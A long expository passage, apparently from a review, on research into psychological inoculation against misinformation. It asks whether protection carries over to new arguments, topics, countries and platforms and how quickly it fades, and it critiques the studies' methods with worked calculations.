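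They would also need to decide how large a gain in judgement is worth having, which depends on how much false news people see. If inoculation makes the criterion stricter by 0.104 and leaves d′ unchanged, as the network meta-analysis estimates, the person in the worked example would call about 73.5% of false posts false instead of 70%, and 33.7% of true posts false instead of 30%. If 50 posts in every 1,000 are false, that person would catch about two more false posts and wrongly reject about 35 more true ones. Cancelling the extra rejections of true posts would take a gain in d′ of about 0.21, which is more than the upper end of the preprint's interval for inoculation.

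## Does protection reach new arguments, topics, people and platforms?

No treatment can show people every argument or headline they will meet, so it needs to improve their judgement beyond its own examples. Researchers check this by varying the test or the people treated. The smallest change is to attack the same belief with arguments the treatment did not mention. Researchers can also change the issue, treat people in another country, or replace the questionnaire with a real social media feed.

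### New arguments on the same issue

Taken strictly, the vaccine analogy implies that refuting one argument should not protect people from another. Vinson (1978) notes in *Resistance to Persuasion*, a master's thesis on inoculation theory, that no doctor would treat Russian flu with an inoculation against Asian flu.

Papageorgis and McGuire tested in 1961 whether the protection extends to new arguments. Students read refutations of some arguments against a truism, and a week later they read an attack on it that used the same arguments for some students and different ones for others. Vinson gives the average ratings on the 15-point scale.

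| What the students read | Belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.23 |
| The attack only | 5.73 |
| A refutation of the same arguments, then the attack | 9.25 |
| A refutation of different arguments, then the attack | 8.70 |

Both refutations helped. Students were almost as well protected against arguments they had never seen refuted as against those they had, and the difference was not statistically significant.

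The results looked different when the attack followed immediately. To compare experiments, it helps to calculate how much of the attack's damage each refutation prevented:

damage prevented = (belief with refutation and attack − belief with attack only) / (belief with no attack − belief with attack only)

| Gap between refutation and attack | Damage without a refutation (points) | Prevented, same arguments refuted | Prevented, different arguments refuted |
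|---|---|---|---|
| None (McGuire's follow-up) | 2.50 | 89% | 1% |
| None (another McGuire experiment) | 2.07 | 60% | 30% |
| One week (Papageorgis and McGuire) | 7.50 | 47% | 40% |

When the attack came immediately after the refutation, people resisted it much better if the refutation had covered the same arguments rather than different ones. After a week, the two kinds of refutation worked almost equally well. This fits McGuire's suggestion that people need days to find reasons of their own. He also thought that they forget the details of the refutation, which removes the advantage of having seen the exact arguments.

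But the rows come from different experiments, and the attack in the week-long experiment did about three times as much damage as the attacks in the others. Later researchers also counted the counterarguments people could produce after an inoculation. The number did not grow over the following days, though it should have if people were spending the week building up arguments.

Other measurements from the week-long experiment suggest a simpler explanation, that seeing some objections fail made the others look weaker too. Students who had read no refutation rated the credibility of the attack's arguments at 53.69 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 70. Those who had read a refutation gave them about 45 or 46, whichever arguments it had covered. There was little evidence that students had developed better arguments of their own. Those who had read a refutation wrote slightly but not significantly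 more arguments, and high school teachers with no training in judging arguments scored the quality at 3.19 out of 5, against 3.01 for students who had read no refutation.

If this explanation is right, a student who discounts a new objection because two earlier ones were poor will discount a good objection just as readily, because the student has not judged it. McGuire could not have detected this, because he wrote the attacks as propaganda and told students afterwards that they should give the messages no particular credence. One of his truisms called for a yearly chest X-ray, which doctors no longer recommend, so a student who had learned to resist every objection to it would have resisted the correct ones.

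Banas and Rains's meta-analysis confirmed that refuting one set of arguments protects people against different arguments just as well as against the same ones. So protection usually extends to new arguments, but nobody in these experiments tested whether it also makes people resist good ones.

### New issues

Researchers call protection that spreads from a treated issue to an untreated one "cross-protection", another term borrowed from immunology. *Inoculation's efficacy with young adults' risky behaviors* (Parker, Ivanov and Compton, 2012) tested inoculation against pressure to have unprotected sex in a three-phase experiment with 120 young adults. The inoculation protected their attitudes on that subject and also toward binge drinking, which it had not covered. This result is attractive for health campaigns because one message could cover several risks.

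The two subjects are similar, though. In both, someone a young person wants to impress may push them to take a risk, and the reasons for refusing overlap. Someone who has prepared the answer "I don't have to do this because my friends do" can use it in either situation. The protection may have carried over because the same argument happened to fit both issues, so a message about sex might do nothing for attitudes to vaccination.

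In *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016), 118 people faced attacks on three related topics that the inoculation message had not mentioned. Inoculated people changed their attitudes less than a control group on two of the three topics. On those two, they also felt more threat and thought of more objections to the attack, and the objections seem to explain most of the protection.

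Two successes out of three are hard to interpret with so few people. With 59 in each group, an effect as large as the average in Banas and Rains's meta-analysis (about 0.43) would reach statistical significance only about 65% of the time, so we would expect about two successes in three tests even if protection spread equally well to all three topics. The two successes may also be overestimates, because in small studies a modest effect tends to reach significance only when chance has inflated it.

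Inoculation can fail even on the subject it covers. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested whether inoculation could protect people's New Year resolutions against a range of challenges. The messages produced the usual sense of threat, but people who read them did no better than people who read no message on attitude, confidence or intention to keep the resolution. This is further evidence that threat alone does not create resistance. The messages may have failed because tiredness and habit defeat more resolutions than arguments do, and refuting arguments does not address either one.

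### Four videos about antisemitic claims

The cross-protection studies changed the topic but kept the audience and the general area of life the same. Technique-based inoculation should protect across larger differences. The largest recent test of this is in *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, from PERIL, an American research lab that studies extremism. PERIL ran the project with a partner called Boundless from January to July 2026 and published the results itself in a short findings brief, not in a peer-reviewed journal. The brief gives percentages without margins of error or group sizes.

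Each video explained the manipulation technique behind one antisemitic claim. The control group watched no video. Everyone then tried to recognize the technique in new posts unrelated to antisemitism. The first study covered Holocaust distortion and had 2,394 American adults, and the second covered the other three claims and had 3,698.

| Claim in the video | Technique taught | Recognized it, no video | Recognized it, video | Gain (points) |
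|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Holocaust was exaggerated or invented | Manufactured doubt | 43% | 72% | 29 |
| Jews secretly control governments or the media | Scapegoating | 43% | 73% | 30 |
| Jews are behind demographic change through immigration | False causation | 23% | 58% | 35 |
| All Jews are responsible for what Israel does | Collective blame | 66% | 87% | 21 |

These gains are large, and the subject really did change. They fit with Guo and colleagues' finding that a lesson on persuasion strategies helped people most with unfamiliar claims. PERIL calls scapegoating the easiest technique to teach and false causation the hardest, but the video on false causation produced the biggest gain because people started from a lower level.

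The gains probably look larger than the protection is, partly because the control group watched no video, so it was not taught the technique's name or told to look for manipulation. Viewers who hear the phrase "manufactured doubt" and then have to find it in a post have an advantage that may have little to do with being harder to fool. PERIL also ran "a stricter check" and concluded that viewers were not simply calling everything manipulative, but the brief contains no figures for it. That check matters most because suspicion has often looked like better judgement in studies of the games.

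The control group improved without any lesson. In the first study, 43% of people who had seen no video recognized the technique at first, 58% did two weeks later and 63% did after four and a half weeks. The viewers stayed at 72% to 75%, so their lead shrank from 29 points to 12. The control group seems to have learned from taking the test, as we would expect if practice matters. Viewers may also have lost some of the skill, so the shrinking lead could reflect both changes.

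PERIL varied the presenter too. A clearly labeled AI avatar taught recognition as well as a human did, although viewers liked and trusted it less, so the lesson does not seem to depend on a trusted messenger. The effect of the 20-second AI version faded more over time than that of the 45-second one.

After watching the video about collective blame, people were much better at recognizing that technique, but they also found the claim that Jews are to blame for Israel's actions slightly more credible than people who had not watched it. The same thing happened when PERIL retested the video and when it tried a slightly different script. If PERIL had tested only recognition, the video would have counted as a success. The result directly supports Fransen and colleagues' doubt that being able to spot manipulation protects people from it. Viewers may have remembered the claim better than the explanation,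 but the brief doesn't identify the cause.

The studies show that people who learn a technique from an antisemitic example can find the same technique elsewhere. None measured whether viewers became less receptive to hostility toward other groups, so they don't support the brief's broadest conclusion, that inoculating people against one type of hate helps to inoculate them against all types.

### From one technique to another

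The experiments on all four videos tested people on a new subject but kept the technique the video taught. Roozenbeek and colleagues did the same, testing each of their videos on posts that used its technique. These experiments can't show whether a lesson about scapegoating helps anyone notice a false dichotomy.

The theory gives conflicting predictions, depending on how the treatment works. If people learn a specific pattern, as the prebunking view implies, a lesson on one technique should not help them recognize an unrelated one. If the treatment makes people pay attention, the lesson should help about equally with every technique. If it makes people suspicious, they should call more posts of every kind manipulative, including neutral ones.

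Testing this would not require new materials. Researchers could show each group one of several videos and then have everyone judge posts that use every technique, along with neutral posts. Suppose there are five videos and five techniques, which gives 25 combinations. In five of them the video matches the technique in the post, and in the other 20 it doesn't. Comparing each group with a control group that watched an unrelated video would separate the three possibilities:

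| Change compared with the control group | Posts with the technique taught | Posts with other techniques | Neutral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learned the specific pattern | More recognized | No change | No change |
| People became more attentive | More recognized | More recognized | No change or fewer flagged |
| People became more suspicious | More flagged | More flagged | More flagged |

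PERIL's videos would suit a finer version of this test because three of the techniques they cover are closely related. Scapegoating, false causation and collective blame all hold a group responsible for something that it did not do, or that only some of its members did. If a lesson on scapegoating did not help people recognize collective blame, there would be little reason to expect it to help with less similar techniques.

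Prebunking would fall short of the "broad-spectrum vaccine" its advocates promise if people had to learn each technique separately. They would need a lesson for each one, and a manipulator could switch to a technique that no campaign has covered. Technique-based inoculation would then have the same weakness as refuting claims one at a time, though on a smaller scale.

### New people

Most experiments have used Americans, Britons or students at Western universities, many recruited through websites that pay people to take surveys. PERIL reports that the skill carried over between demographic and ideological groups, but all its participants were American adults on one such website, Prolific. People who take surveys regularly are used to rating scales and to looking for what researchers want.

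Two studies in India produced conflicting results. Iyengar and colleagues reported a favorable result, but their study had no control group. In 2023 Trisha Harjani and colleagues reported a randomized trial of an inoculation game adapted for India and found no evidence that it protected players. The controlled trial deserves more weight. Harjani's co-authors included Roozenbeek and van der Linden, two of the best-known proponents of these games, which also makes it less likely that the researchers set out to find a null result.

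A null result in a new country can have causes other than a difference in psychology. The adaptation may have lost something, the players may have found the game or the rating scale unfamiliar, or the test posts may not have resembled the misinformation they usually see. Researchers can separate these explanations only by checking whether players understood the lesson, for example by asking them to identify the technique in an obvious case. If players can identify it but still trust misleading posts as much as before, the problem is that recognizing the technique didn't help them resist it. If they can't, the game didn't teach them the technique, and the theory remains untested in that country.

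In the broadest international test, published in 2024, Tobia Spampatti and colleagues tried six inoculations against real-world climate disinformation with 6,816 people in 12 countries. The inoculations focused on scientific consensus, trust in scientists, transparent communication, the moral case for climate action, accuracy and positive emotions. The disinformation weakened people's belief in climate change, among other harms, and the inoculations gave almost no protection.

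Van der Linden and colleagues' first climate experiment had gone much better, but its inoculation rebutted the same petition that people then read, whereas the messages in the 12-country experiment had to work against varied claims. The countries, messages and attacks all differed between the two experiments, so the failure may have more to do with how loosely the messages matched the attacks than with nationality. Some of the six themes also differ greatly from McGuire's method. Making people hopeful about climate action, for example, does not give them arguments against false claims about climate science.

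Protection has failed most clearly when inoculation was tried on new people. Two large randomized tests found little or no protection, and the favorable results from other countries come mainly from surveys inside the games or from studies without a control group. Protection rarely fails as badly against new arguments on the same issue, and it has failed that badly on new issues only in small studies. Few controlled tests exist outside Europe and North America, so the results for new people could still improve, but for now a campaign that has succeeded in the United States should be tested again before it is shown in India.

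van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, make a similar recommendation. They expect the meaning and frequency of manipulation techniques to vary between cultures and platforms, so an inoculation may need a different example, or even a different technique, in each place. That is sensible advice, though it weakens the case for a universal treatment. If every country needs its own version, the cost of prebunking depends on how much testing each one requires.

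### New settings: Instagram

Van der Linden and colleagues tested inoculation on Instagram users, who scroll quickly and had not signed up for an experiment. They ran a 19-second video as an advertisement between the stories of British users aged 18 to 34, an age group they chose because recent research suggests that younger people are more susceptible to misinformation. The video warned about emotional manipulation and showed a made-up headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", as a weakened example of fearmongering.

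The campaign ran for six days in February 2025 and reached 375,597 people, but only 45,285 of them, about 12%, watched at least half of the video. Between one and ten days later, the researchers showed these viewers a second advertisement with a quiz question. It presented one invented news headline, and viewers had to pick the right manipulation technique from two options. A control group who had not seen the video got the same question. The researchers stopped at 403 answers from each group, so the result is based on 806 answers.

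| | Correct, no video | Correct, video | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 days after the video | 38.2% | 59.6% | 21 |
| Five months after the video | 44.0% | 66.4% | 22 |

A gain of 21 points is far larger than the few points that Roozenbeek and colleagues achieved on YouTube. Some of the difference comes from the control group's low starting point. The control group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options, while people who watched the video chose the right answer somewhat more than half the time.

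How people ended up in each group matters more. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign people at random, so the researchers used birth months and put users born in April, July or October in the control group. This is a reasonable substitute for random assignment, since there is no obvious reason why people born in April would be better or worse at spotting manipulation than people born in June. But the researchers then kept only the viewers who had watched at least half of the video about manipulation, while the control group still included people with every level of interest.

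If the video taught nothing, the 12% who were willing to watch it would have scored 59.6% without it. For the control group as a whole to score 38.2%, the other 88% would have had to score about 35%, so the willing viewers would have started more than 24 points ahead. That is a large gap, so selection probably doesn't account for the whole gain, but it could easily account for part of it.

Answering the quiz was also voluntary. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the question answered it, and the response rate among viewers (0.85%) was two and a half times that in the control group (0.34%). Van der Linden and colleagues argue that self-selection biased both groups alike, because people in each chose whether to answer, but the different response rates suggest that it may not have.

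The five-month result has the same problem, but worse. Viewers scored 66.4% in July, up from 59.6% in February, though nobody had reminded them of the lesson. The control group improved by almost as much. Both groups probably did better because different people answered, and more of them were interested in the subject. Only 244 viewers responded in July, compared with 432 people in the control group, and the researchers can't tell whether any of them had answered the first quiz. They acknowledge that more motivated users may have responded. The survey is therefore consistent with an effect that lasted five months but doesn't establish one.

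The researchers also counted clicks on a link to learn more about the science of inoculation. People in the video group clicked it 0.31% of the times they saw it, compared with 0.11% in the control group. The researchers treat this as a change in behaviour, but the difference is only two clicks per thousand, and people who choose to watch a video about manipulation are already more likely to want to read about it.

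For anyone planning a campaign, the average effect on everyone reached matters more than the effect on those who watched. If the video raised scores by the full 21 points among the 12% who chose to watch and did nothing for the rest, the average gain was about 2.6 points. The advertisements were also cheap. At the reported price of $8.25 per thousand showings, they cost roughly $7,300. In this best case, that is about 75 cents for each additional viewer who answered one question about one technique correctly.

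Like the YouTube test, the quiz had no neutral headline, so it can't rule out that viewers became more suspicious in general. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that identifying a technique is only a first step toward resisting it, and that they have no data on whether viewers argued back against the headline or found it less credible. Google paid for the study and the campaign, and three of the five authors worked for Reality Team, the American organisation that ran the campaign with the researchers. An independent team should repeat the experiment, though neither fact discredits the results.

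Studies with simulated feeds, which can assign people at random, have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues used a simulated feed and put "limited effectiveness" in their title. Simulated feeds are less realistic than the Instagram study but allow a better comparison. The Instagram study found a larger effect, which needs more confirmation because its comparison was weaker.

### New settings: Google's campaigns

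In 2022 Jigsaw, the Google unit that worked on the YouTube videos, ran a prebunking campaign in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia against misleading claims about Ukrainian refugees. It later ran one in Germany. According to van der Linden and colleagues, Google has now shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people.

View counts measure delivery and give little evidence of whether people became harder to mislead. This also applies to the videos that PERIL gave to online creators, which got 78,700 views on TikTok and Instagram. People watched them for 749 hours, about 34 seconds per view, so many must have seen most of a 45-second lesson. The watch time and the 1,190 shares and reposts are encouraging signs that people will accept such lessons from someone they follow, but nobody tested these viewers afterwards.

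A platform could run the missing comparison at almost no cost. Before a campaign, it could randomly select some users who will never see the advertisement, then compare their behaviour with that of the remaining users, including those who skip the video. It could count how often each group shares posts that fact-checkers later rate as misleading, without needing a quiz or volunteers.

Outside researchers rarely manage this because it requires so many participants. Suppose one user in a thousand shares such a post in a given month and a video reduces this by a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a study would need about 1.5 million people in each group. The whole Instagram campaign reached a quarter as many people as one group would need. For a campaign that reaches hundreds of millions, groups of that size are a small fraction of the audience.

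### Harder arguments

The attacks in all of these experiments were either essays full of doubtful facts or posts short enough to read in a few seconds. None was a moral or philosophical argument that a careful reader would struggle to answer. People meet such arguments in religious recruitment, politics and conversation with good debaters, and a skilled manipulator can use them.

Here is one, close to an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972:

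1. If you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, you ought to do it.
2. Death from hunger is very bad.
3. You can prevent some of these deaths by giving money away.
4. So you ought to give money away until giving more would cost you something of comparable importance.

Many philosophers take this argument seriously, and some accept the conclusion. Suppose that a fraudster replaces the third step with "You can prevent some of these deaths by giving money to my organisation", and that the organisation does nothing. The new version contains no false dichotomy, scapegoat or emotional language, so someone who has watched every video on manipulation techniques would find nothing to flag. Listeners can protect themselves by checking each step and noticing that the weak one is an ordinary factual claim, which seems stronger than it is because of the moral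 claims around it.

Many moral convictions resemble McGuire's truisms, because nearly everyone holds them and few people have had to defend them. Most people are sure that it is wrong to abandon a friend in trouble, for instance, but might not be able to explain why to a clever opponent. His theory predicts that such convictions should be easy to shake and that inoculation should help a great deal. He never tested this, because his truisms were about health.

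Fact-checkers can't sort moral arguments into true and false, so an experiment would need different test items, with flaws that researchers plant themselves. They could write two versions of each argument, matched in topic, length and tone, and hide a flaw in only one. The charity argument above is such a pair. Another flaw they could plant is a word that changes its meaning halfway through, as in "Every law needs a lawgiver, nature has laws, so nature has a lawgiver."

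Half of the participants would study a few weakened examples of flawed arguments, with an explanation of each one's flaw, and the other half would read something unrelated. Everyone would then judge new arguments, some sound, some with the flaws from the examples and some with other flaws. Participants should say which step they reject as well as whether they accept the conclusion, because someone can reject a flawed argument for a bad reason. If the inoculated group rejected more of the flawed arguments than the other group did, and no more of the sound ones, its judgement would have improved. If it rejected more of both, the treatment would have taught people to dismiss arguments they can't answer.

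Researchers should eventually also test protection against someone arguing in person. Unlike a written argument, a person can drop a weak step when the listener notices it and try another, which makes the belief harder to defend.

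## How long does protection last?

Most of the experiments so far tested people within minutes of the treatment, but a campaign has to work for weeks or months. In a 1962 study, McGuire tested how long resistance persists by presenting the attack a few minutes, two days or seven days after the defence.

McGuire expected protection against the refuted arguments to decline steadily as people forgot the refutations. He expected protection against new arguments to grow at first, as people collected reasons of their own, and then decline as the initial shock wore off. He expected a supportive defence to give little protection at any delay.

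Vinson's figures allow a rough check of how long protection lasts. In McGuire and Papageorgis's first experiment, the attack came two days after the defence and lowered undefended beliefs from 12.62 to 6.64. Beliefs with a refutational defence stood at 10.22 after the attack, so refutation had prevented 60% of the damage, compared with 13% for the supportive defence. In the other experiments, refuting the same arguments prevented 89% and 60% of the damage when there was no gap before the attack, and 47% when the gap was a week.

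That is a decline, as McGuire expected. But the results of the two experiments without a gap differ by more than those of the two-day and one-week experiments, so we can't tell from these numbers how fast protection fades.

Banas and Rains's meta-analysis did not support the predicted rise and fall in protection, but it is one source of the common estimate that decay becomes visible after about two weeks. Because studies with longer delays also differ in other ways, a better test gives everyone the same treatment and varies only the delay.

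### The Bad News game, with and without repeated tests

In 2021 the psychologist Rakoen Maertens and three co-authors, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, published *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, which reports three experiments. Participants played either *Bad News* or *Tetris*, then rated the reliability of headlines, some of which used a misinformation technique.

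In one experiment, 151 people rated headlines again at regular intervals, and the protective effect stayed stable for at least three months. In another, 194 people had no regular tests, and after two months the effect had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

The regular tests seem to have made the effect last. In a further experiment with 170 people, the researchers found that players' memory of their earlier answers to particular headlines did not explain this. More likely, each test made players recall the techniques and practise spotting them, which someone who plays the game once at home would not do.

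The experiment without regular tests was small, so a modest effect could have remained without being statistically significant. The result shows that protection fades but not that it disappears.

### Three explanations and five experiments

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested text, game and video inoculation in five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. The team included staff from Jigsaw, which distributes the videos.

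They compared three explanations of why protection lasts or fades:

- *Motivation:* An inoculation makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to resist. Protection fades as the feeling does.
- *Memory:* People resist because they remember what the inoculation taught them. Protection fades as they forget.
- *Both:* Motivation helps people to learn and remember the lesson, but how long protection lasts depends mainly on memory.

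The researchers measured memory with 12 factual questions about the treatment, such as whether it had mentioned false petitions. To measure motivation, they asked people how much they agreed, for example, that thinking about climate misinformation motivates them to resist it.

The 1,825 participants either read the climate inoculation text against the Oregon petition or did a control task. They then read the petition's claims on the same day, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Each person took the final test only once, which avoids the problem with the regular tests in 2021.

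The game experiment used *Bad News* and had 674 people rate misleading posts. The other three experiments used Roozenbeek and colleagues' video on emotional language and measured how well people could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. One of these three found a 30-second version of the video about as effective as the full version, which lasts 1 minute 48 seconds.

The table shows the effect of a single treatment as *d*, compared with people who received none. The video figures come from the last experiment, which used the short version.

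| Treatment | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24* | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

(An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less in the following three weeks. This pattern is easier to see if we calculate what would have happened at a constant rate of decay. Suppose the effect shrank by the same percentage every day. The first two figures for the text then give the daily rate:

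ln(0.739 / 0.384) / 8 = 0.082

At that rate the effect would halve every eight and a half days. After 29 days it would be 0.739 × e^(−0.082 × 29), or about 0.07. The researchers measured 0.28 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.47), so the decay must have slowed.

Forgetting often slows in this way. A simple formula for it is:

effect after *t* days = 0.739 × (1 + *t*)^(−b)

The eight-day result gives b = 0.30, and the formula then predicts the later result well.

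| | Day 8 | Day 29 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant daily rate | 0.38 (fitted) | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Slowing decay | 0.38 (fitted) | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Measured | 0.38 | 0.28 | – |

The prediction for day 180 is only a guess, because it extends a curve through three measurements with wide margins of error. It also depends heavily on the curve's shape. If forgetting slows, a single page of text could still have a small effect after half a year.

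Maertens and colleagues see a similar pattern across the formats, with most of the protection that is lost fading soon after the treatment, and take it as evidence against McGuire's idea that protection first grows. The text experiment can't settle that, because McGuire expected growth only against new arguments, and the participants faced claims that the text had already refuted. They also took no test between the first day and about the eighth, so a brief rise after two days would have gone unnoticed.

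### Why text seemed to outlast the game

Maertens and colleagues think the text's effect lasted longer because the text dealt with one claim, so people have little to remember and can easily recognize the petition. *Bad News* players have to spot six techniques in posts on any subject. Format probably doesn't explain the difference, because in a study of COVID-19 misinformation that the researchers cite, the effects of texts about techniques faded faster than those of a game about techniques.

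This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that the game fades faster is weak. After eight or nine days the two effects were 0.38 and 0.24, and chance could easily produce that gap with groups of this size. The game groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220, and the researchers accept that this may be why some effects missed significance. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Lewandowsky described the effects as nearly the same for all three formats. That claim is also too strong, because the three treatments had different outcome measures, which makes their effect sizes hard to compare.

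The text also had an advantage that has little to do with inoculation, because the page that refuted the petition also told people the scientific consensus, which the test asked them to estimate. After reading the page and then the petition, people raised their estimate from 84.7% to 92.1%. If the page had only protected them, their estimate would not have changed. Some of the effect that lasted for a month may have come from people remembering the consensus figure.

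Maertens and colleagues describe the result for video in two ways. They write in their abstract that text and video can remain effective for a month, but in their discussion that the effects of the game and the video lost significance within two weeks without a booster.

Testing probably explains the difference. A booster is a later repetition or reminder meant to restore a fading effect, and the researchers count a quiz on the material as one. In the last video experiment, everyone rated posts right after watching, and the effect was still 0.23 a month later. In the first, different people took the test on each date, so nobody in the delayed group had practised. The month-long effect was therefore found in people who watched a video and then took a test, whereas most YouTube viewers would get only the video.

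### Memory reminders and threat reminders

The last video experiment also tested the explanations against each other. About nine days after the inoculation video, participants watched a second video, and about 20 days after that they rated posts again. The second video was one of four:

- a video unrelated to manipulation
- a threat reminder, with emotional music and a warning about manipulative content but no explanation of how it works
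- the original inoculation video again
- a memory reminder, which explained emotional manipulation again without the music or the warning

Each group had about 444 people. The table gives effect sizes (*d*) for how well they told manipulative posts from neutral ones, compared with people who never saw an inoculation, and for how much the second video added to their memory and motivation, compared with a single viewing.

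| Second video | Telling manipulative from neutral posts | Added memory | Added motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.23 | – | – |
| Threat reminder | 0.26 | 0.10* | 0.02* |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06* |
| Memory reminder | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12* |

(An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

The memory reminder nearly doubled the remaining effect. The difference between the memory reminder and the unrelated video is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The threat reminder added almost nothing, and Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory matters most.

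That conclusion partly fits the text and game experiments. A month after treatment, inoculated people in both were no more motivated to resist misinformation than the control groups, but they still remembered more. Motivation is therefore unlikely to have sustained any protection that remained.

However, the threat reminder is a poor test of the motivation account because it did not make people more motivated. It failed to prolong protection, but greater motivation might still have done so. The researchers think that a warning alone had little chance of working, since people also need something to think about and learn.

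The results for the repeated video are a problem for the memory account. People who watched the original video twice remembered at least as much as people who got the memory reminder, but they were hardly better at judging posts than people who had watched it once. The other boosters had similar results. Reading the climate text twice instead of once improved memory by 0.74, but it improved resistance to the petition by only 0.19, which was not significant. A five-minute version of *Bad News*, in which players reviewed three techniques of their choice, improved memory by 0.54, but a month after the first game the researchers found no significant protection in any group.

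Four boosters improved memory, but only one of them clearly improved resistance over a single treatment. Remembering facts about a lesson may not be the same as being able to use it. The memory reminder might have worked better than the repeated video because it explained the technique in a new way, and people often learn more from varied repetition than from identical repetition, but nobody has tested this explanation.

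Maertens and colleagues also used a statistical model to test whether memory and motivation explained the effect of inoculation. People who remembered more resisted better in every experiment. But the researchers could not randomly assign how much people remembered, and anyone who pays close attention to surveys is likely to do well on both the memory questions and the posts. The booster comparisons are more convincing because the researchers randomly assigned the videos.

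A campaign's second short video should repeat the explanation rather than the alarm. The 30-second video worked about as well as the longer one, so the money for a longer video might be better spent on showing people a reminder.

### Election rumors, one week later

Reminders are easier to provide if they can be written quickly. Mitchell Linegar, Betsy Sinclair and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write prebunking articles before the 2024 US election. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where Sinclair works, experts refined a single prompt until the articles needed no editing, and the model then wrote the rest using information from the federal government's cybersecurity agency. Articles that received further human review were no more effective.

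The researchers recruited 4,293 registered voters and assigned each one to a rumor about voter fraud, voter rolls, hacking, voting machines or the "blue shift", in which ballots counted later favor Democrats. Some people read a prebunking article about their rumor, while others read about remote work and urban planning. Everyone then read a persuasive article, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart, that promoted their rumor.

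Belief in the rumor rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who had not read the prebunking article and fell slightly among people who had, a difference of 0.55 points. A week later the difference was 0.17 points, still statistically significant but less than a third as large.

The effect in Linegar and colleagues' study faded faster than that of the climate text, which kept about half its effect after eight days. But the two studies measured different things. In the climate experiment, people read the petition just before the test, so those tested after eight days were relying on an eight-day-old inoculation. Linegar and colleagues' voters read the Breitbart article minutes after the inoculation, so their result shows how long a difference in belief lasts after an attack, not whether a week-old inoculation would help against a new one. The difference could also shrink because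 the untreated voters forgot the Breitbart article, without anyone losing protection.

Broader attitudes changed less. The prebunking article raised people's confidence in the accuracy of the national vote count by about 0.19 points, but this gain disappeared within a week, according to the study's preprint, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024). People seem to retain an answer to a specific rumor longer than a general feeling of trust. The researchers suggest that countering general skepticism about elections may take repeated boosters.

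WashU also reports that the reduction after a week was roughly one point among Republicans and ideological moderates. That is hard to reconcile with an average reduction of 0.17, because groups that large would have raised the average much more unless belief had risen among everyone else. The researchers found no rise in any partisan group. The one-point figure may describe change since the start of the study rather than the difference from the control group.

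### How dropout and repeated tests distort the answer

People who return for a second survey differ from those who don't. In the climate text experiment, 24% of participants were missing at the second date and 48% at the third. In the video experiment with boosters, 60% were missing after a month. The researchers had chosen participants to match the US population by age, but those who stayed averaged 53, compared with 46 in the earlier video experiments.

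This matters because the same-day effect of that video, 0.30, comes from all 5,703 people who took the first test, and the effect after a month, 0.23, comes from the 2,220 who stayed. Maertens and colleagues compare the two and conclude that the video kept 78% of its effect. An invented example shows what could go wrong:

| | Effect on the same day | Effect after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive half, who return | 0.45 | 0.23 |
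| Inattentive half, who drop out | 0.15 | Unknown |
| What the researchers see | 0.30 | 0.23 |

In this example the researchers would also report that about 77% of the video's effect remained, which would make protection seem to last longer than it did. The people who came back had lost about half of the effect, and nobody knows how much the others lost.

Dropout can also make protection seem to fade when it hasn't. If the people who return after a month already knew how to spot emotional manipulation before they saw the video, they had little to learn from it, so the effect measured then would look smaller than the initial one.

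Maertens and colleagues checked that dropout rates were similar across groups, differing by less than ten percentage points. That makes it more likely that the groups were still comparable a month later, but the people tested on the last day may still differ from those tested on the first. In the video experiment, everybody took the first test, so researchers could use the public data to recalculate the same-day effect for only the people who stayed.

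Repeated testing usually makes protection appear to last longer, as in the 2021 *Bad News* experiments. In his dissertation, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2022), Maertens treats repeated testing and test items that vary between studies as problems for the whole field.

But repeated tests can also make protection look shorter-lived if the control group learns from them. PERIL's untreated participants improved so much over four and a half weeks that the viewers' lead shrank by more than half. Something similar could have happened in the 2025 *Bad News* experiment, in which the control group took all three tests and each inoculated player took only one after the game. The researchers accepted this design because earlier studies had found little improvement in control groups. If the control group did improve, the game's effect would have seemed to fade faster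 than it did, and the design would explain some of the apparent difference between the game and the text.

### What a longer test would need

None of these studies followed people for more than about three months. The only longer result, from Instagram after five months, compared different volunteers on each date. Only the small *Bad News* experiment lasted two months without regular tests.

A better experiment would inoculate people once and test separate groups after one, three, six and twelve months, with a control group for each date. Everyone would take a short test before the treatment, so researchers could compare the people who return with those who don't. If the effect kept fading more and more slowly, as it did in the climate experiment, it would be about 0.16 after six months. For an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 640 people in each group on the day of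 the test. If two thirds dropped out, the study would have to recruit about 1,900 per group.

In the experiments, people usually face one attack, at a time the researchers choose. In real life, someone inoculated before an election might see the same rumor 20 times before voting.

The effect of those encounters is hard to predict. On the memory account, each one could remind people of the refutation and act as a booster, so protection would last longer than in the laboratory. Or each could persuade them a little more, until the inoculation no longer had any effect. Researchers could test this by sending a misleading post every two weeks to half of the inoculated people and half of the control group. If the gap in resistance between inoculated and control participants stayed larger among those who saw the posts than among those who didn't, the posts would be acting as reminders.

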